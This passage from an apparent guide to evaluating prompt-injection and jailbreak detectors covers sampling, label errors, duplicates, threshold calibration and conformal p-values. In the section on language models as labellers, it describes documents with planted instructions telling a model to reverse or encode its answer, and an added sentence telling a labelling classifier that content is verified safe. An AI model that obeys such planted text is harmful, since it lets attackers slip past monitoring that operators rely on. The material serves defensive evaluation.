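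Reviewed production alerts come from the traffic that the detector monitors and need no extra reviewing, but they include only items that the detector flagged.

### Attacks that nobody reviews

Suppose a detector scores a million items and raises 1,000 alerts, and reviewers confirm that 100 of them are attacks. If those are the only labelled attacks, the detection rate will appear to be 100%, because the detector caught every known attack.

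To find missed attacks, the operator also has to label items below the threshold. A random sample of all these items wastes most of the labelling effort, so the operator can divide them into score bands and label a larger share of the higher bands. The operator then weights each attack found by the number of items in its band divided by the number labelled in that band.

| Score band | Items | Labelled | Attacks found | Weight | Estimated attacks |
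|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Just below | 9,000 | 900 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Lowest | 990,000 | 9,900 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The estimated detection rate is 100 ÷ 240, or 42%. A random sample of 10,800 items from below the threshold would contain one or two attacks on average instead of five. The estimate is still fragile, because a single attack in the lowest band accounts for 100 of the 240. If the reviewers had found no attacks in that band, the estimate would have been 71%, and if they had found two, it would have been 29%.

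Skipping the lowest band would remove this noise but could hide most of the misses. Biswas found that the attacks his three detectors missed had average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007, much like ordinary harmless text. When misses score that low, reviewers can't use the detector's own score to find them. Bands based on a differently built second detector may concentrate the missed attacks better.

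Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a smoother version that Pinterest uses every day. Its purpose is to estimate the share of views that go to forbidden content. The chance of sampling an item is proportional to

views × (risk score^γ + ε),

and each sampled item's weight is divided by that chance. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a very low risk score can be drawn. The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky items. In a simulation where about 0.5% of views were violations, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few items with tiny sampling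 chances had enormous weights.

A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much less informative, the interval widened by 63%, while the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

### Attacks hidden in the harmless set

Logged traffic that an operator assumes to be harmless usually contains some attacks. If a share c of these items are attacks, the measured false-alarm rate is actually the flag rate of the mixed sample, (1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR.

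Suppose 30 of 10,000 items labeled harmless are attacks, and the detector flags 80% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless items. It raises 24 correct alerts and 10 false ones, but the operator counts all 34 as false and measures a false-alarm rate of 0.34%. To bring the measured rate down to 0.1%, the operator raises the threshold until only ten items score above it. If nine of those ten are attacks, the true false-alarm rate has fallen to 0.01% and the detection rate from 80% to 30%. This mistake loses more detections when the detector is better at ranking attacks above harmless items.

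To correct this, reviewers need to read only the 34 flagged items and relabel the attacks, since only flagged items can be false alarms. The few attacks left among the unflagged items barely change the denominator. Reviewing alerts is therefore enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, provided that the sample was drawn without regard to the scores.

Contamination can also be wrongly blamed for a high false-alarm rate. With its threshold set on Dolly for 5% false alarms, MTK flagged 20% of WildChat prompts presumed harmless on Llama-2. For hidden attacks to explain the whole increase, at least 16% of those prompts would have to be attacks, even if MTK caught every one. Tehabsim and colleagues removed the WildChat prompts that contained explicit jailbreak markers, and the results changed little. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain a fourfold increase, but even one hidden attack per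 thousand prompts would matter to an operator with a 0.1% target.

Some items in attack sets may not count as attacks. BIPIA includes planted instructions such as a request to recommend a book, and Biswas dropped these because a detector is arguably right to let them pass. On the full set, his detectors gave attacks about the same average score as harmless documents. Liu counted such instructions as injections. Operators worried about any takeover of the application should count them, while those worried only about harmful takeovers may leave them out. They need to decide before labelling, because the choice can change a detection rate more than a new detector would.

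### Label mistakes larger than the rate itself

Even careful labellers make mistakes, and a small error rate can be larger than the false-alarm rate the operator wants to measure. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 harmless items and 10,000 attacks, with 0.5% of each mislabelled, so that 50 attacks are labelled harmless. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags 45 of those attacks, along with 10 items that really are harmless. The measured false-alarm rate is then 55 ÷ 10,000, or 0.55%, more than five times the true rate.

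If the operator knows c, here 0.5%, the formula for contaminated sets can be solved for the true rate, by a subtraction like the one in the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

FPR = (measured rate − c × TPR) / (1 − c) = (0.55% − 0.45%) / 0.995 ≈ 0.1%.

But the operator has to estimate c, for example by asking an expert to recheck r of the items labelled harmless. With n items labelled harmless and m for the measured rate, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

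[m(1 − m)/n + TPR² × c(1 − c)/r] / (1 − c)².

With 2,000 rechecked items, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself and five times the 0.03 points that perfect labels would give. The expert would have to recheck about 45,000 items, more than the whole test set, to cut the recheck's contribution to 0.03 points. Reading the 55 apparent false alarms instead would reveal the 45 mislabelled attacks. The algebraic correction is a last resort for when nobody can re-read the items.

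In live traffic, where attacks are rare, the same labeller hardly affects the measured false-alarm rate but greatly lowers the measured detection rate. Among a million items with 1,000 attacks, the labeller marks about 5,000 harmless items as attacks. The detector correctly does not flag nearly all of these, but they count as missed attacks, so its detection rate appears to be 15% instead of 90%.

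Dobi and colleagues face this problem when they estimate how common violations are. They usually publish the uncorrected figure, and apply the correction when the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share of violations.

### Near-duplicates across datasets

Test results overstate a detector's performance when the test set contains near-copies of its training data. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test attacks are near-copies of training attacks, and the detector catches 98% of those and 50% of the rest. Its measured detection rate is 69%, although it will catch only half of new attacks. Near-copies of harmless training items in the test set similarly lower the measured false-alarm rate.

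Duplicates are common because public collections borrow from each other and attackers reuse text. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that 10.5% of the items it audited were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the injections they confirmed on web pages to 54 templates, so a random split of those pages would put the same templates in both training and test data.

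Researchers have several ways to find test prompts that copy training data. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) counts the test prompts that share any run of 13 words with the training data. To catch paraphrases, it also represents prompts as lists of numbers and records how close each test prompt is to its nearest training prompt. Goehausen and Sousa group two texts together if they share at least about 80% of all the five-character sequences found in either, then put each whole group into either training or test data. They used this split only as a check, and their headline results come from an ordinary random split. Their audit also looks for prompts that appear in several datasets with conflicting labels, where any verdict counts as an error in at least one dataset.

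Removing training examples from the test set is not enough if the remaining test examples come from the same generator as the training data. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half in PIGuard's published training data, and none from the test half. Restricting the test to the unseen half lowered PIGuard's detection rate at 1% false alarms only from 97.9% to 95.1%, because PIGuard had learned BIPIA's kind of input. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted InjecAgent's attacks in τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had seen and 55.8% of the ones it had not. Holding out a whole source is therefore a stricter test, and *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that it lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912.

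However, duplicates in a sample of live traffic should stay. If one customer's software sends the same harmless template in 500 of 10,000 requests and the detector flags it, the false-alarm rate on that traffic is at least 5%. After de-duplication, the template counts as one false alarm in about 9,500 items.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Random harmless traffic contains few of the items most likely to cause false alarms, so researchers write them on purpose. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. A ProtectAI detector, for example, classed the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an injection.

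The researchers ranked words by frequency in attack data and in harmless data, and kept those that ranked much higher in the attack data. A language model and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one of the remaining trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them by hand. The table gives each detector's results under its own decision rule.

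| Detector | False alarms, ordinary harmless text | False alarms, NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI v2's accuracy on harmless text fell from 86.2% to 56.6% when trigger words appeared. A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily fix this. Biswas set thresholds for 1% false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, but his three detectors still flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of the prompts in NotInject. False alarms also tend to rise with the number of trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, although LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces, flagged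 none.

To train their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu ran a first version on each entry in its vocabulary separately and noted which words it classified as attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences with those words, then retrained the detector from scratch with the sentences added. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and detection rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the test sentences, from the same instructions, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with GPT-4o-mini's style.

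The false-alarm rate on NotInject is not the rate users will see, since most harmless traffic contains no such words. If a share h of harmless traffic is of the hard kind, then

FPR = h × FPR(hard) + (1 − h) × FPR(ordinary).

With Biswas's false-alarm rates of 46% on hard harmless items and 1% on ordinary ones, the overall rate is 1.05% if one harmless item in 1,000 is hard and 1.9% if one in 50 is. A test set of 1,000 hard items and 9,000 ordinary ones would give 5.5% if the results were not reweighted to match real traffic. The operator should measure the two groups separately and estimate h, the share of harmless items that are hard, by searching the logs for trigger words.

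The best share of hard items in a test set depends on h. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate of the overall FPR is most precise when each group's size is proportional to its share of traffic times √(FPR × (1 − FPR)), where FPR is the group's own rate. Hard items then make up about 9% of the harmless test items when h is one in 50, and 0.5% when h is one in 1,000. A tenth is a reasonable default because it also leaves enough hard items to show which words cause false alarms.

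A good result on NotInject doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate on other data. Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard returned the same scores on every input he tried, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, which contain no instructions. NotInject's prompts are also short, with a median of 21 tokens, and Li and Liu warn that they may not represent specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. Better hard examples can come from an operator's own logs or from real pages that quote attacks, such as the tutorials and news articles that Khodayari and colleagues removed from their web scan.

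### Language models as labellers

Labelling thousands of items below the threshold is tedious, so operators increasingly give the job to a language model. At Pinterest, this cut the cost per label by about 95%. Dobi and colleagues compared models with a single review by a trained non-expert, using experts' labels as the truth. A majority vote of three models had an F1 score 1.8 points below the single reviewer's in one policy area and 0.6 points below in another. A majority vote of three people beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points.

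A labeller that matches a human reviewer may still not be accurate enough. In the first area, the three-model vote's false-positive rate was 2.7 points lower than the single reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate on those test items was at least 2.7%. The items may have been harder than average, but a labeller with a similar rate cannot pick out one attack among 1,000 items without help.

A model used to check a detector may also miss the same attacks as the detector. Biswas planted instructions in documents that told the model reading them to reverse its answer or encode it. At thresholds set on ordinary prompts, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 69% of these attacks, and a general-purpose model asked for a verdict missed 80.5%. If an operator finds attacks only through these two and their misses are independent, then out of 100 such attacks the detector catches 31 and the model finds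 about 13 more. The detector's detection rate then appears to be about 70% instead of 31%. If the model finds only attacks that the detector also caught, the rate appears to be 100%. The model ranked these attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.909, so lowering its threshold would recover some of the ones it missed, but the operator would have more harmless items to read.

An attacker can also include text aimed at the labelling model. When Biswas added a sentence to each attack saying that the content was verified safe and that the classifier should answer "No", the labelling model's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same sentence made the attacks easier for Prompt Guard 2 to detect, raising its average score from 0.03 to 0.35.

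Rewording the question to catch more attacks can also cause more false alarms. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the wording that caught 93% of indirect injections also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

Automatic labels for a model's outputs have similar problems. Tehabsim and colleagues audited 40 outputs that HarmBench, a benchmark with an automated judge, had scored as harmful. Only 3 met a stricter standard that required the harm to be actionable. The judge may have applied its own standard correctly, but an operator who counted every output it labeled harmful as a successful attack could overstate the number of successes by a factor of about 13. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts instead of harmful outputs.

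Researchers can use a small human-labelled sample to correct rates estimated from a model's labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the model's error rates on such a sample and then applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates similar corrections with 20 to 200 human labels for 2,000 items, where at least 10% of items are positive. Rare attacks require far more human labels, because even a small error in the model's estimated false-positive rate can exceed the attack rate being estimated. Dobi and colleagues therefore mostly check items without violations. They draw these items by the same weighted sampling as the main estimate, because a model may make more mistakes on popular or risky content.

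People can label fewer items if they treat the model's verdicts as score bands and sample from each. Suppose the model labels 100,000 items and calls 600 of them attacks. People read 200 of those 600 and confirm 30, which implies 90 real attacks. They also read 2,000 of the other 99,400 and find one, which implies about 50 more. The estimate of 140 attacks takes 2,200 human labels and does not require the model to be accurate. As with the detector's own bands, the least certain part is the estimate of 50, because it rests on a single attack found among the items the model called harmless.

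## Measuring the false-alarm rate and setting the threshold

An operator can use a trustworthy set of harmless items to measure a detector's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, or to choose a threshold that meets a target rate. Either result depends on the few items that trigger false alarms, so chance has a large effect on it.

### Three alarms in 1,000 items

Suppose a detector flags 3 of 1,000 harmless items, a measured false-alarm rate of 0.3%. If the items are independent and each has the same probability p of raising an alarm, the number of alarms X among n items follows a binomial distribution:

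P(X = x) = C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items out of n. Another 1,000 items from the same traffic might well produce one alarm or six. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples.

The textbook 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of items. For 3 alarms in 1,000 items, it runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, although a rate cannot be negative. It can also contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that it contains a true rate of 0.5% in 94.5% of samples of 591 items, but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 items, the interval for a sample with exactly one alarm ends just below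 0.5%, and about 15% of samples have exactly one alarm.

The Clopper–Pearson interval works directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the true rate at which 3 or more alarms would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would. For 3 in 1,000, this gives 0.06% to 0.87%. The Wilson interval has a closed formula,

(X + κ²/2)/(n + κ²) ± κ√n/(n + κ²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + κ²/(4n)), with κ = 1.96,

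and gives 0.10% to 0.88%.

Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or one of its close relatives for most purposes. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it often contains the true rate in far more than 95% of samples. An operator who has to prove that a detector meets a limit may still prefer Clopper–Pearson, because it contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples whatever that rate is. Wilson's interval contains it in only about 84% of samples when the true rate is so low that samples average 0.18 alarms. In that case, the interval misses the true rate when a sample has one or more alarms, because its lower end is too high. These misses do not matter to an operator who needs only the upper end.

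An operator who needs only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate can put the whole 5% error allowance on that side. For 3 false alarms in 1,000, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.77%, so the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.5%.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 0.6% and 2.0% for MTK at a 1% target, based on 3 and 10 alarms among 500 prompts. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals for these rates are 0.12% to 1.74% and 0.96% to 3.65%. Both contain 1%, though the second barely does.

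### How many harmless items it takes

If n harmless items produce no alarms at all, the one-sided 95% limit is the rate p at which that would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the exact formula to plan small drug trials. Up to 31% of patients on initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin lose hearing permanently. If none of seven patients on an added protective treatment does, the rate with the treatment is below 31% with 90% confidence.

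Solving the formula for the sample size gives the number of harmless items needed to show that a false-alarm rate is below a limit. A test that allows a few alarms needs more items than one that allows none.

| Alarms allowed | To show below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 | about 77,500 | 46% |
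| 10 | 1,693 | about 16,960 | about 169,600 | 77% |

The last column shows that the smallest test can fail a detector that meets the limit. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but it has a 78% chance of raising at least one alarm among 299 items and failing. An operator who expects a true rate of half the limit needs several times the minimum sample to be likely to pass.

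Reports of zero false alarms should be read the same way. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents a detector that finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among stored activations and scores the prompt by the share of those neighbours that come from attacks. One configuration raised no false alarms on image inputs. The whole test set had about 1,000 harmless items, text and images together, so this result can at best show a rate below 0.3%, which is not enough to confirm the 0.1% limit used to choose the thresholds. The paper does report Clopper–Pearson bounds for its zero counts.

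### Many items from one user

The binomial formula assumes independent items, but false alarms tend to cluster by user and by template. The usual adjustment is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes from survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the average number of items per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two items from the same user. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

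Suppose a test set has 10,000 harmless prompts, 20 from each of 500 users. If the within-user correlation ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8 and the prompts are worth about 2,080 independent ones. If none of them raises an alarm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.14% on the false-alarm rate, compared with 0.03% if all the prompts were independent. With no alarms, however, the data contain no information about ρ. A cautious operator would assume ρ = 1 and count users instead of prompts, which raises the limit to 0.6%.

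This adjustment can be large. In one real example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on language model benchmark scores, grouping related questions made the standard error up to three times as large, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions.

When there are some alarms, the operator can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole users, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

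1. Group the harmless items by user.
2. Draw users at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many users as the original. Some users will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Include every item from each drawn user and calculate the false-alarm rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose 12 of the 10,000 prompts raise alarms, all from one user. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which treats the prompts as independent, is 0.06% to 0.21%. In the bootstrap, that user is missing from 37% of the resamples and appears three or more times in about 8%, so the interval is 0% to 0.36%. Even this is too narrow, because the bootstrap can only reuse the users in the original sample. One affected user among 500 is compatible with up to 1.1% of all users being affected, and if each affected user had 12 of 20 prompts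 flagged, the rate per prompt would be about 0.67%.

*GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for adjustments that estimate variance from clusters, because these adjustments give too low a variance when there are few clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals based on the normal approximation fail on small, clustered sets of questions. For attack detectors, the relevant count is probably the number of users with at least one false alarm, since those users determine the estimate.

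The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters in this way. The method requires the operator to know which records belong together. *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (2021) raises this as an obstacle for experimenters who do not keep individual records, and a provider that strips user identifiers from its logs has the same problem.

### The threshold as a quantile

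The operator scores n harmless items not used to train the detector and uses one of the highest scores as the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues define the threshold for a target false-alarm rate α as the empirical (1 − α) quantile, the score that a share α of these items exceed.

If the threshold is the k-th largest of the n calibration scores and the detector flags anything scoring higher, k − 1 calibration items raise alarms. The false-alarm rate that matters is the share of all harmless traffic that scores above the threshold, and it depends on which n items the operator drew.

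If scores have no ties, the share of harmless traffic that scores higher than a random harmless item is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate with the threshold at the k-th largest of n harmless scores is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. It follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution with mean k/(n + 1), regardless of the detector's quality.

For 200 calibration items and a 5% target, the natural threshold is the 10th largest score. The false-alarm rate then follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution, with a mean of 4.98% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets would give a true rate between 2.4% and 8.4%, and 45% would give one above the target. If the threshold is the 11th largest score, exactly 5% of the calibration items raise alarms, but 58% of calibration sets would give a true rate above the target.

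In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets from two bell curves two standard deviations apart. For each data set, they chose a threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on that data set. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five separate parts of the data, did no better.

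Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the relative spread of the false-alarm rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of calibration items at or above the threshold. With 10 such items, the true rate is typically within about a third of its target, and with 100 it is within about a tenth. Getting within a tenth would take 10,000 harmless items for a 1% target and 100,000 for a 0.1% target.

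After setting MTK's threshold on 200 curated prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues found excess false alarms, with a lowest measured rate of 11.6% on ToxicChat. The Beta distribution also shows that bad luck is unlikely to be the cause. At a 5% target, a random calibration set of 200 prompts would produce a rate at least that high only about once in a thousand draws.

### Choosing a safer score

An operator who wants more than an even chance of meeting the target has to choose a higher score. Tong and colleagues provide a rule for this, which they call the umbrella algorithm because it works with any detector that produces scores. The rate at the k-th largest score exceeds α exactly when fewer than k of the n calibration items fall within the top α of harmless traffic. The number that do is binomial, so

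P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

The rule sets the threshold at the k-th largest score, using the largest k for which the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the target is at most δ. The operator chooses δ, often 5%. With 200 items, a 5% false-alarm target and δ = 5%, the probability is 2.6% for k = 5 and 6.2% for k = 6, so the threshold is the fifth-largest score instead of the tenth.

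This method is closely related to the confidence intervals above. With the fifth-largest score as threshold, 4 of the 200 calibration items raise alarms, and the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for 4 in 200 is 4.5%. For 5 in 200 it is 5.2%, which is above the target. The limit is valid even though the threshold comes from the same data, because n, α and δ determine the rank before anyone looks at the scores.

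The extra safety reduces detection because the average false-alarm rate at the fifth-largest score is 2.5%, half the target. In the two-bell-curve setting that Tong and colleagues simulated, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2.5% reduces detection from 64% to 52%. More calibration items shrink this loss, as the next table shows for a 1% target. The middle columns describe the threshold whose average rate meets the target, and the last two describe the umbrella threshold with δ = 5%.

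| Harmless items | Rank for a 1% average | Its chance of exceeding 1% | Umbrella rank | Its average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 3rd largest | 42% | largest | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10th | 46% | 5th | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100th | 49% | 84th | 0.84% |
| 100,000 | 1,000th | 50% | about 949th | 0.95% |

Below a certain sample size the rule returns no threshold at all. Even the largest calibration score has a probability (1 − α)ⁿ of exceeding the target, so the method needs

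n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 items for a 5% target, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. These numbers match the zero-alarm row of the earlier table because the calculation is the same. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if setting the threshold at the largest score cannot guarantee control of the false-alarm rate, no lower threshold can. The paper adds that the guarantee requires no minimum amount of training data, although a poorly trained detector will catch few attacks.

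According to Tong and colleagues, the main limitation is that the harmless items must be independent draws from a single distribution. Clustered items violate this assumption, so 10,000 scores from 200 users who each send 50 prompts give much less assurance than the table suggests.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error guarantees to any model's output, reaches a similar threshold by a different argument. It gives each new item a p-value:

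p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 6 of 200 calibration items score at least as high as a new prompt, its p-value is 7/201, or 3.5%. Raising an alert whenever p ≤ α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α on average.

The only assumption is that the new harmless item and the calibration items are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. If no scores tie, the new item's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (highest) to n + 1. The numerator of p is that rank, so the probability that p ≤ α is ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only make p larger, so the bound still holds. With 200 calibration items and a 5% target, an item raises an alert if it scores above the 10th-largest calibration score, the same threshold as before.

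A p-value of 3.5% means that about 3.5% of harmless prompts would score at least as high, not that the prompt has a 3.5% chance of being harmless. Attacks left among the calibration items by mistake usually make the p-values too large, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025).

The conformal guarantee is an average over both the new item and the draw of the calibration set. Bates and colleagues consider a company that pays for one calibration set and uses it for years. If many companies did this, they would meet the target on average, but 45% of those with 200 items and a 5% target would exceed it for as long as they used the same set. The umbrella method instead guarantees that at least a share 1 − δ of companies meet the target. This stronger guarantee is why it needs 299 items for a 1% target when the conformal rule needs only 99. With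 99 items, the conformal threshold is the largest calibration score, and the true false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

Bates and colleagues also built adjusted p-values that hold at all thresholds at once for a given share of calibration sets. With 1,000 harmless items and 90% confidence, their adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8% and the smallest possible one from 0.1% to about 0.46%. A classical bound that adds the same margin to every p-value would raise the smallest to about 4%, too high to flag anything at a 1% target.

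Reusing the calibration set also makes the p-values along a stream dependent, because an unlucky set shifts them all in the same direction. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) apply conformal p-values to a stream of jailbreak prompts to detect when a new attack method has appeared. They state that the conformal guarantee covers a single observation and does not make the p-values along a stream independent. They therefore set their alarm threshold on whole validation streams and average the evidence over the last ten prompts.

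A similar solution works for conversations, whose messages are not exchangeable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a failure detector on complete robot runs because the steps within a run are correlated. This limits the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. An operator could likewise calibrate on the highest score from each harmless session. The target false-alarm rate would then apply per session, and the threshold's precision would depend on the number of sessions.

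### A test on phishing emails

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with common alternatives in *ConformalGuard*, using three detectors to separate legitimate emails from phishing and spam. One was BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on 26,202 emails. The others were the general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for a probability of phishing without training them on examples.

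They aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate and set the threshold in four ways. Three used a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. The first of these used the raw scores, the second used temperature scaling, which rescales all scores by one fitted constant, and the third used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. The fourth was the conformal rule, calibrated on 2,000 other legitimate emails. A separate test set had 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, with the detection rate in brackets.

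| Detector | Distinct scores | Raw or temperature-scaled | Isotonic regression | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% (99.6%) | 1.3% (99.7%) | 0.6% (99.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% (93.8%) | 4.0% (93.8%) | 0.8% (87.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% (88.7%) | 1.5% (88.7%) | 0.1% (56.4%) |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which calibrate probabilities rather than thresholds, made no difference for the two general-purpose models. Claude returned only 11 different scores, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, so a threshold can divide the emails it scored at only a few points. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the threshold falls in the same gap between them as before.

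The conformal rule stayed below 1% for all three detectors, but its advantage over the raw threshold for Claude looks larger than calibration theory can explain. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate near 4% should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, while a 1% limit allows 17. Chance cannot account for that gap. Either the validation emails differed from the test emails, or the raw threshold fell on a tied score and flagged every email with that score. In the second case, an operator could get most of the conformal rule's benefit by checking how many harmless items the final rule flags, including ties.

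The result also does not show that the conformal threshold reliably keeps the false-alarm rate under the target. With 2,000 calibration emails, a detector with finely graded scores would exceed 1% in about 47% of calibration draws. Bista and colleagues repeated the BERT test with random subsets of the calibration set and found that the false-alarm rate varied by 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000, around a mean of 0.6%, which matches the 1/√k rule. They report no variation with all 2,000 because there is only one way to choose the full set. A fresh set of 2,000 emails would give a slightly different rate.

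GPT-4o lost the most detection in meeting the target. Its next available threshold had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, so the conformal rule moved to the next stricter one, at 0.1%, and detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Bista and colleagues would reject the detector at this target. When they sampled GPT-4o's answers with some randomness and averaged three per email, it produced 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2% of unwanted emails at a 0.5% false-alarm rate. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80.0% at a 1.1% false-alarm rate, but 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random number, so the same email could get a different verdict on another day.

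A guarantee on the false-alarm rate does not ensure that the detector catches any attacks. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, notes that a system can satisfy an error bound by never acting. In one run, a baseline for sorting intrusion alerts met its error target without automating any alerts, though this did not recur when Li retrained it. Li proposes requiring a minimum rate of action alongside the error limit. For an attack detector, that would mean fixing a minimum detection rate in advance and rejecting any detector that cannot reach it at the target false-alarm rate.

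The threshold arithmetic depends only on how the scores of harmless items rank, so it applies to attacks on AI systems as well as to emails. Coarse scores are also a problem for attack detectors, because many are general-purpose models that answer a question, and some guard models give nearly every item a score of 0 or 1. The detection rates do not carry over, because about 71% of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam, and the emails came from public collections that a simple classifier could tell apart 97.7% of the time. Operators of attack detectors may also need stricter false-alarm targets. At 0.1% false alarms, BERT still caught 96.8% of the unwanted emails, but Claude caught only 4.0%. The false-alarm guarantee also stops holding when the traffic changes. With its threshold set on legitimate emails from one collection, BERT flagged 2.1% of those from another.

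### Picking the best of many

All these guarantees assume that the operator fixed the detector before looking at the calibration data. Suppose an operator tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 299 harmless items, and every version has a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of raising no alarms, which would seem to show that its rate is below 1%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version raises no alarms is 64%. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which lowers that chance, but the operator cannot know by how much.

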